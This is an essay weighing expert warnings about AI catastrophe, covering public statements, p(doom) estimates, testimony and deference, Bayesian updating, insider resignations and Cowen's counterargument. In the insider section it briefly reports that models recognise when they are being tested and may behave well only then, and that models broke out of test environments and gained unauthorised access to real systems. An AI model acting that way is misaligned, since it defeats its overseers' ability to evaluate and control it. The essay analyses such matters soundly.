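# How much weight expert warnings about AI risk deserve

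## The warnings, the people who gave them, and what makes someone an expert

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Since 2023, many of the scientists who founded modern AI, and the heads of several companies that sell it, have said publicly that it could cause a catastrophe. Some mean human extinction, while others mean mass unemployment or a nuclear war in which a machine had a part in the decision to launch. Most people cannot check the reasoning themselves, since that would take years of study in several fields, but they can ask how much weight these people's warnings deserve.

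The most serious warnings are about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Writers use the term loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples from both sides of the debate, including a 2023 article in which Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, seems to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. The paper proposes using "existential" only for extinction. But the wider definition is the usual one, and it includes catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as one where people permanently lose control of their machines.

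### Six public warnings

The best-known warning is a single sentence, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. The statement asks the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability or date, does not explain how extinction would come about, and proposes no policy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 people had signed it by the day of release.

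The statement drew attention because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists alive, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, but no leader of Meta did. The organisers sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The second group includes a climate scientist, a professor of constitutional law and Bill Gates. It also includes Martin Hellman, whom the release counts as one of three signatories with a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but he won it for cryptography. Readers have to go through the list by hand to count how many signatories have relevant knowledge.

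The next large statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, called for a specific measure, a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement later passed 71,000 signatures.

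Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton and Bengio again, alongside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Five signatories were Nobel laureates, including two physicists, an economist and Beatrice Fihn, who led the anti-nuclear campaign that won the 2017 peace prize. It is hard to say what they all feared, because the preamble's concerns range from economic obsolescence through the loss of civil liberties to extinction, and anyone troubled by just one of them could sign in good conscience. The signatories also did not all think they were asking for a ban. Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

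A month earlier, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, they cited engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the gradual loss of human control.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, issued a joint statement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford was one of the four organisers. The statement is four sentences long, and its predictions are cautiously worded. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The only danger they name is large-scale job displacement,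 which they mention alongside major gains in living standards, and they do not mention extinction.

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the breadth of the list of signatories, which runs from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, to "tight and vague" wording. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". One of the organisers, Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, also acknowledged how little is known, saying "we are driving in the fog". Much of the warning therefore consists of the people best placed to predict AI's economic effects reporting that they cannot. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, may be the most telling signatory. As Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *‘We are driving in the fog’*,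 Acemoglu had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", and has since grown more worried about disruption in the near term. A doubter's signature is more informative than an enthusiast's, although signing a text this mild did not require Acemoglu to concede much.

Three days later, a group in Rome warned about nuclear war. Taboada and Torres Fonseca (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration*, count more than 30 Nobel laureates at the closing of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly. CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* adds scientists, religious leaders and former political leaders to the signatories. In the Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), they mainly worry that AI inside nuclear systems leaves people little time to judge in a crisis, or takes the judgement away from them. They want a treaty against reckless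 use of AI in nuclear command and a rule that no automated system ever makes the final decision to launch. They also ask for the means to slow frontier AI development in a coordinated way, and for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

The Rome signatories wrote that AI "will likely cause mass job loss". The economists had written that it "could bring risks" of that kind, so the stronger claim about employment came from the group with less expertise in it. Part of the difference may come from drafting, because a text that must satisfy hundreds of economists tends toward weaker verbs.

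The most technical of the warnings appeared on 28 September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when AI systems take over the research that produces AI systems. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which better AI does research faster, the research yields still better AI, and years of progress shrink into months or less.

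According to Chan and colleagues, whether the loop would speed up or die away depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. This number reflects both the growth of the automated research workforce and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is below 1, the rising difficulty outweighs the growth in the workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress holds its pace, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. The estimates they cite lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited, that the evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop is mixed, and that they have no direct evidence on the delay from long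 training runs.

They foresee three dangers: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and a state or company that got ahead could escape the checks on its power. They mention extinction once in this discussion, as a possible result of lost control "at the extreme". Unlike the signers of the statements, they explain their reasoning in the paper. Anyone who doubts their conclusion can challenge the estimate of *r*, whereas someone who doubts the one-sentence statement of May 2023 can examine only the people who signed it.

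Experts who warn about AI are therefore making several different claims. A count of the Nobel laureates behind these documents would combine economists worried about jobs with peace campaigners worried about missiles, and it would include Acemoglu at least twice. Some people have also backed warnings on different subjects. Brynjolfsson signed the sentence on extinction in 2023 and then organised a statement that leaves extinction out. Those positions are consistent, so signing the milder text doesn't show whether someone accepts or rejects the graver one.

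### Hinton's prize, and the doubters

Hinton's name carries as much weight as any in these lists, largely because of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He shared it with John Hopfield "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, with connections that grow stronger or weaker during training. Hopfield built one that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Hinton developed it into the Boltzmann machine, which uses mathematics from statistical physics, the study of systems with very many similar parts. The machine learns the features that its training examples share, and can then sort new images or generate ones similar to the examples.

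So the Academy honoured Hinton's work on how machines learn and did not assess his views on what AI will do to the world. Hinton is cheerful about the authority the prize lends those views. In the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton*, he says it will help when he talks about AI risk: "It will make people take me more seriously." In the same article, he advises young researchers to ignore the boundaries between fields.

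In *Banquet speech*, delivered in Stockholm, Hinton (2024) separated short-term risks, such as surveillance, cybercrime and new viruses, from a longer-term existential threat. "We have no idea whether we can stay in control", Hinton said of machines more intelligent than people. Hinton was describing the state of a technical field after a career spent working in it. Hinton also said that companies chasing short-term profits will not put safety first. That may well be true, but it is a claim about how firms behave, and Hinton's work on the Boltzmann machine has no bearing on it.

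Several people with comparable credentials reject these warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to end humanity. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, has compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive only as fast as people and institutions adopt it. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that computer scientists are often poor judges of how a technology will affect politics and society.

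These are different objections, and doubters in general differ among themselves as much as the worried do. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. Five of the speakers argued that other catastrophes matter more than an AI takeover, and four argued that fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions or crowds out attention to real problems. Two argued that nobody can validly put a probability on something that has never happened, which is not the same as arguing that the risk is low.

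### What the numbers mean

Those who do estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe informally call it their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. Each figure is a personal judgement about how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to make it do what people intend, and how well governments will cope. The term became known far beyond the group that first used it in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew a huge audience.

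Experts who estimate the risk from AI differ in which event they mean and by what date. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, at over 10% for extinction within a decade, and Amodei at 25% that things go "really, really badly". Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates seem similar, but Hubinger's implies a higher annual risk if each risk is spread evenly over its period. On that assumption, 10% in ten years is about 1.05% a year, while even 20% in thirty years is only 0.74%. Amodei's 25% cannot be compared with either, because things can go very badly without human extinction. Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking every respondent the same question.

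### Expert, testimony, deference

An expert is someone who knows far more than most people about a field and can answer new questions in it more reliably. This definition follows the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose *Experts* (2001) requires both the knowledge and the ability to apply it. Someone who has memorised an encyclopedia of medicine but cannot diagnose a patient is not an expert. For AI risk, the ability to answer new questions is harder to establish than the knowledge. Hinton clearly knows a great deal about neural networks, but whether AI will ruin civilisation is a new question, and people disagree about which field it belongs to, or whether it belongs to any field in which someone has learned to give reliable answers.

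Testimony, in or out of court, is a person's statement that something is true, treated as evidence for it. Almost everyone knows their own date of birth only because somebody told them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls testimony an indispensable source of knowledge. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, finds that most philosophers agree on its importance, going back to David Hume, who thought there was "no species of reasoning more common, more useful". Philosophers still disagree about how and when it works.

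Deference means moving one's own belief toward an expert's because the expert holds it. It can be partial, as when someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% hears Hinton's figure and moves to 5%. Experts defer too. In a 2024 question session at METR, Hinton put the danger above 50% as a purely personal impression, and at 10% to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. The published figure already reflects other people's doubts, so a reader who lowers it further because LeCun disagrees may be counting the same disagreement twice.

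People who dislike the warnings often call them an appeal to authority, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy. The fallacy is to conclude that a claim is true because an eminent person makes it. This reasoning fails when the person is eminent in a different subject, as when a patient takes a radiologist's word on interest rates. It also fails when the speaker leaves out equally qualified people who disagree, or when someone uses a name to end an argument that evidence should decide. But it is reasonable to think a claim more likely to be true because the person making it has a record of being right about similar questions, and to rely on that judgment until better evidence is available. A patient who accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan is reasoning in this second way and commits no fallacy.

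Arguing that AI will probably destroy us because Hinton has a Nobel Prize is a fallacious appeal to authority. But it is an ordinary inference from testimony to conclude that the danger is greater than one had assumed because Hinton understands these systems and reports that nobody knows how to control much smarter ones. To resist that inference, a critic has to show that Hinton's knowledge does not extend to the question, and calling the inference an appeal to authority does not show this. The critic would need to show that Hinton is engaged in what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing, which is passing judgement in a field where one lacks the evidence or the skills to judge.

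On one view, these warnings should make everybody else take the danger far more seriously, because the people who understand the machines best say that the machines might kill everyone. Many of them built their careers or fortunes on AI and have every reason to say the opposite, so they would be much less likely to talk this way if there were nothing to fear. On the opposing view, what AI does to the world depends mainly on how governments, companies and ordinary people behave. People don't learn about that behavior by building the machines, and brilliance is no substitute for studying it, so a great computer scientist's alarm deserves about as much weight as that of any other intelligent person who reads the news.

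## The case for giving the warnings weight

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never looked at the evidence and could not judge it if they did. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists many beliefs of this kind, about his car, his heartbeat and the safety of nuclear power plants, and admits that he has no evidence for any of them. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of them but not for all, because much of it requires long training and life is short.

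Hardwig thinks it can be rational to believe an expert's claim without being able to check it. He describes a person, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim. B's reason may be that A has carried out the long inquiry the claim requires. B has not done that inquiry, could not do it competently, cannot assess A's results and may not even understand them. If that made B's belief irrational, Hardwig argues, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

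He also rejects the advice to think for oneself, at least as a general policy, because someone who followed it on every subject would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A patient who doubts a diagnosis should ask another doctor rather than read up a little and self-diagnose. On this account, a person who has never trained a neural network and dismisses Hinton's worries after an evening's reading is making the same mistake as a patient who self-diagnoses.

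The comparison slightly overstates the case for the warnings. Hardwig confines his argument to claims for which there is evidence, and he trusts experts most where sustained inquiry is an effective way of finding the answer. Doctors can learn from many earlier patients with the same complaint, but AI researchers have no earlier case of a civilisation building superintelligence. Hardwig's argument therefore applies fully to what Hinton says about how neural networks learn and whether anyone knows how to control them. It applies to a forecast of extinction only as far as studying neural networks helps to predict that outcome. But the case for the warnings requires only that they deserve some weight, and testimony can deserve some weight even when it is too weak to oblige anyone to defer to it.

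Hardwig himself denies that an expert's word is evidence for the claim. He regards it as evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, since a layperson who hears that someone has evidence does not add to that evidence. Luca Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, replies that this is false if evidence means whatever makes a claim more probable. Testimony makes it more probable that the expert has good evidence, and the existence of good evidence makes the claim more probable. Support does not always carry across two steps like this, but Moretti uses a theorem about when it does to argue that it carries here. Moretti seems right about the listener, who is the person who matters in this debate. Hinton's warning does not add to the existing evidence, but a listener who had none of that evidence learns something about what it contains.

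### A warning as a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds a person gave the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

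Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe starts with odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If eminent scientists are three times as likely to issue a warning when a catastrophe is coming as when it is not, their warning raises the odds to 3 to 49. That is a probability of about 5.8%, almost triple the original estimate. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 1.2 to 49, a probability of about 2.4%.

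| Starting probability | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 25% | 52.6% |

Nobody has measured the ratio for AI warnings, but it depends on how likely scientists like Hinton would be to speak out if a catastrophe were coming, and how likely they would be to do so if there were nothing to fear. Suppose the first probability is 60%. If the second is 20%, the ratio is 3. If the second is 50%, because people who think about a powerful technology all day are easily alarmed by it, the ratio is 1.2. So the dispute is mostly about false alarms. (Two warnings with a ratio of 3 each make a ratio of 9 only if the people who gave them reached their views independently, and many of these signatories know one another's work well.) Those who give the warnings weight point to four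 things that should make a false alarm less likely.

### Researchers with reputations to lose

Strangers predict the end of the world all the time and would do so whether or not it was coming, so their predictions have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Hinton, Bengio and Russell reached their positions by persuading other specialists, over decades, that their work was sound. In the philosophy dissertation *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, Bennington (2020) adds that experts owe their status and influence to their reputation for thinking well. Experts therefore have more to lose than laypeople if they turn out to think badly.

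*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, collects statements from eleven prominent AI scientists and engineers. One is Ilya Sutskever, a co-inventor of the image-recognition network AlexNet and a former chief scientist of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". His reason was that current training methods rely on people supervising the AI, and people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Other specialists can check that reasoning, and they would criticize a leading scientist who got it badly wrong.

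One objection is that prizes and citations reward past work, and no peer reviewer has checked anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2011, an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for the probability that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate". It is also unclear whether these researchers are risking much. If Hinton is wrong about the next thirty years, few people will be able to hold him to account, and anyone who signs a statement with hundreds of colleagues shares the blame with them.

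Eminent experts can also be tempted by attention. Bennington discusses Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who argued, against the consensus of his field, that an alien craft may have entered the solar system. Loeb's willingness to take the criticism could mean that the evidence is good or that he enjoys the attention. Vetting by peers therefore adds the most credibility to the technical part of a warning. Sutskever's report that no method exists for controlling superintelligence falls squarely within the expertise that other specialists have tested, whereas an estimate of the chance of extinction does not.

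### What insiders can see

Company staff work with unreleased models and hear what colleagues say in private. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but "express fear privately". Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising very capable AI, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both and reports that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly "spooked" over several months. Its reporters thought it reckless not to take these insiders seriously, given what they can see.

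Some of what insiders report is quite specific. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that models now recognise when people are testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests, in which case the tests reveal little about how it will behave elsewhere. Evan Hubinger's public reply to Coxon is more important. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out that Hubinger is responsible for the work he is describing. If Anthropic had a good plan, he would know about it and would have little reason to deny it. His statement must therefore be very strong evidence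 for the narrow claim that the company has no such plan.

Outsiders have had some chance to see whether the insiders' worries are well founded. PBS reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents fall far short of an AI takeover, but people who had already worried about controlling these systems had less reason to be surprised by them.

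However, Axios itself describes the insiders' warnings as "impossible to validate or appraise". Secret information that nobody can check is a poor basis for a large change of mind, and insiders have been wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Three years later, insiders were still saying self-improvement would happen soon.

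Marks's remark about seniority is also ambiguous. Senior people see the most unreleased work, so they would be the most worried if that work were frightening. But Anthropic's founders started the company because they were already worried about AI, and they are still among its most senior staff. The remark doesn't show whether people grow more worried as they gain access, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

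Insiders also have no private information about most of what would determine whether a dangerous model destroys civilisation. They know how capable the next system is and how well their colleagues can control it, but they have no more evidence than anyone else about how governments would respond to a disaster or whether people could recover from one.

### Experts who changed their minds

In May 2023 Hinton told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is under threat when "smart things can outsmart us". O'Brien (2023) reports in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Hinton had recently changed his views about the reasoning abilities of the systems he had spent a lifetime studying. Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, and had joined a call for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. These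 conclusions were unwelcome to both men because they cast doubt on the value of their life's work. People usually find reasons to think well of what they have built, so presumably both men had strong reasons to conclude otherwise.

Bennington's dissertation is about when a change of mind deserves this extra credit. Bennington defines a conversion as going from believing a claim to believing it is false, not just ceasing to believe it. A convert has held both positions, and so can see the evidence for each more easily than colleagues who never changed their minds. One of Bennington's examples is Richard Muller, a physicist who doubted that climate change was real and later accepted that humans are its main cause.

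For Bennington, a conversion counts as evidence only if it rests on evidence. An outsider can look for four signs of this:

- The convert still uses the same standards of evidence as the other experts in the debate.
- The convert appears to have moved because of evidence.
- No bias explains the change better.
- The convert's new view yields new predictions that come true.

Bennington also thinks a conversion means more when the expert had little to gain from it and much to lose.

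Hinton does fairly well on this test on the question he changed his mind about, which is how well neural networks can reason. That question is in his own field, he gave the performance of recent systems as his reason, and AI's progress since 2023 has confirmed his view. The test is harder to apply to the further claim that capable machines could cause human extinction, because experts on that question have no agreed standards of evidence for Hinton to follow, and the decisive prediction cannot come true in time to be useful.

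Bengio's case is less clear-cut. He had already worried for years about AI's effect on jobs, automated weapons and biased data, and his concerns grew and spread to new dangers, so he did not convert in Bennington's strict sense. But he seems not to have wanted this change. If Anyone Builds It quotes him asking people in 2023 to convince him that there was no need to worry, "because I'll be so much happier", and adding that nobody had managed it. This makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation. Still, someone who has just seen a startling machine may give that experience too much weight, and Bennington lists this among the biases that affect experts as much as anybody.

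Under Bennington's test, a scientist who stopped worrying would get exactly the same credit as one who started. But the public is much less likely to hear about that scientist, who may just go back to work, than about a famous researcher who becomes frightened. Without a count of both kinds, the conversions that people have heard of are a biased sample. Other experts did not change their minds at all. LeCun saw the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio and was not alarmed. Neither was Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and who now runs an AI company in which Hinton has invested. Gomez told O'Brien that the fears were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. If the evidence in 2023 had been overwhelming, it would have convinced more of the people best able to judge it.

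Some experts' estimates also change too quickly for the latest one to deserve much confidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a p(doom) above 80% in 2023 and said it had been about 20% two years earlier. He may have had good reasons for the change, but an estimate that rose by about 60 points in two years could presumably fall as quickly.

### People who paid to speak

A warning is more believable when the speaker gives up something for it that an insincere person would not. Economists call this a costly signal. Several of the people who have warned about AI gave up jobs or money to do so, though some gave up much more than others.

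Hinton's sacrifice was probably the smallest. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, but he was 75 and retiring anyway. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, complained to O'Brien that Hinton had not spoken out during a decade in a position of power there. She was thinking particularly of 2020, when Google ousted Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Google later forced Mitchell out too. Gebru and Mitchell lost more than Hinton did, and they were warning about discrimination and other present harms. Anyone who treats sacrifice as a sign of credibility should consider them credible too.

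Daniel Kokotajlo's sacrifice was much larger. He worked on governance at OpenAI, which asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, according to reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He left in 2024 without signing, believing he would lose his shares. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, he estimated that the shares had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, but did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

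OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would, though he acknowledged that its exit documents had contained a provision for cancelling them. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost less than he expected. That hardly weakens the evidence of his sincerity, which depends on how much he thought he would lose when he made the decision.

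Coxon, a 27-year-old who trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned after four months at Anthropic. He told Axios that his shares there would have vested two months later, and that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he was hardly promoting them, since he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He may have been rewarded in other ways, as his post drew more than 150 million views according to Fortune (2026), but he cannot have counted on that when he wrote it.

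Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, not fake, and thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would have to.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His warning is mainly about how the company works. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes an essay in which Robinson describes OpenAI's method as trial and error and argues that this "guarantees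 periodic failures", which grow in scale as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson also told NPR that the culture was broken (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). He watched those launches from the inside, which gives him an expertise on this subject that neither Hinton nor any outside critic can match.

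People who leave in protest have selected themselves, which limits what all these cases can show. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and, even if AI were perfectly safe, each had a one in a thousand chance of becoming frightened enough to resign in public. The chance of at least one such resignation would be 95%. In a dangerous world it could be no higher than 100%, so a resignation is at most 1.05 times as likely there as in a safe world. Stronger evidence has to come from how many people leave, how well placed they were, and what they report.

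Self-selection can also hide worry. The staff who stay and say nothing include some who are worried but cannot afford to leave, or who have signed away the right to criticise. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI researchers who tried to publish on the risks of AI. He suspected that many of the others who had left by then shared his fears, though he could not speak for all of them. Some of the clearest warnings have come from people who kept their jobs. Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon in public while still working for Anthropic, so nobody can dismiss them as disgruntled former employees. However, people who choose a career in AI safety are likely to have been worried from the start.

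In 2023 Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70%, and he plainly believed what he was saying. Giving up most of one's wealth is excellent evidence of holding such a belief but much weaker evidence that 70% is the right number, since people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs.

### From a credible concern to a probability

Suppose all of this is sound and the warnings together deserve a likelihood ratio as high as 10. Someone who started at 2% should move to about 17%, but someone who started at 0.1% should move only to 1%, and the argument doesn't show which of them started in the right place. It shows that the concern is credible, which is a much weaker conclusion than that a catastrophe is likely. A credible concern, in this sense, is one that nobody should dismiss without a specific reason to think the people giving the warnings are wrong.

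The experts' own figures don't settle how large the risk is. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90%, which is close to saying that he does not know. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training AI on human feedback, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future in some way by then, and a journalist could put either figure in a headline.

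Even the *If Anyone Builds It* collection criticizes such numbers. It objects that people in Silicon Valley trade them "like baseball cards", and that a single figure doesn't show whether the speaker thinks the world can't prevent a disaster or could but won't. It urges readers to treat the figures as reports of an emergency, and argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would justify extreme alarm. That may be so, but the argument concerns how much risk is tolerable, and it applies equally if catastrophe is unlikely.

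Deference can also lower a person's estimate. A reader who agrees with Kokotajlo's 70% but thinks Hinton, who estimates 10% to 20%, is the better judge should move toward Hinton's figure.

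## The case that knowing AI is not knowing society

In May 2023, the month of the one-sentence statement on extinction, the economist Tyler Cowen warned in a column that the Star Tribune carried that Americans were about to trust the wrong experts on AI. He accepted that Hinton was sincere and that nobody had done more for the recent progress of neural networks, but doubted that this made Hinton a good judge of how AI will affect the world.

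### The wrong experts

Cowen starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when he thinks America botched testing, kept schools closed far too long, vaccinated too few people too slowly and did needless economic damage. Public-health experts, he says, often had the dominant voice. He doesn't call them incompetent, but says their training taught them to put public safety above everything else and didn't teach them to weigh it against lost schooling and work. He quotes Anthony Fauci, the most prominent of these experts, as saying afterwards, "I'm not an economist."

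Cowen also finds no systematic cost-benefit analysis in the warnings about AI. Such an analysis would have to count the diseases AI might cure, the other catastrophes it might help prevent, such as an asteroid strike, and the dangers of pausing. He thinks the warnings also engage little with the economics of work. He argues that machines that free up labour have been a major source of material progress, that the United States had full employment despite a great deal of automation, and that the government could support workers who had to change jobs. Hinton had said that AI "takes away the drudge work" and "might take away more than that". Cowen writes that these remarks made him downgrade Hinton's judgement.

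Cowen concludes that "true expertise on the broader implications of AI" lies outside the field of AI. His best example is a world with many AI systems, which might check one another as rival human institutions do. Modeling this would require an advanced understanding of political science and the other social sciences as well as computing, and he asks who has that today.

Cowen also suggests why inventors might be alarmed by a technology that does far more good than harm. Even if the benefits are three times the harms, the harms may be enormous, and the inventor has to live with having caused them. Cowen points out that how people feel about their work differs from how it affects society. If he is right, regret like Hinton's would be fairly common even if AI turned out well, which makes it weaker evidence of danger.

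The pandemic comparison only partly supports Cowen's argument. Excessive caution could explain the closed schools and the economic damage, but not too little testing or too few vaccinations, which were failures to protect people. Even when deciding whether to close schools, governments needed doctors to judge how deadly the virus was, as well as economists to estimate the harm from closing them.

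A cost-benefit analysis of AI depends on the probability of catastrophe, which an economist has to get from somebody else. Suppose a pause in AI development would delay new medicines but lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save an expected 80 million lives, enough to justify a long delay. If it lowered the chance by only one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 lives, and the delay could easily cause more deaths than that.

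Cowen cites Albert Einstein, who urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to build nuclear weapons and said in 1954 that the world would be better off without them. Cowen thinks most Americans accept the trade-off of having them. He concludes that experts from other fields "often turn out to be more correct" than those in the supposedly relevant one. But one example doesn't show that this happens often, and Cowen acknowledges that Einstein may yet prove right.

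*Against Conflating Expertise*, a forum post, makes the same case by asking whether a master mechanic of Gutenberg's day could have predicted the effects of the printing press. One commenter asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had foreseen better than the inventors. Replies named the internet and nuclear weapons, and credited the novelist Wilkie Collins with the idea that mutual destruction might keep the peace. These examples don't show that novelists predict the effects of inventions better than physicists do, because they leave out the novelists who guessed wrong.

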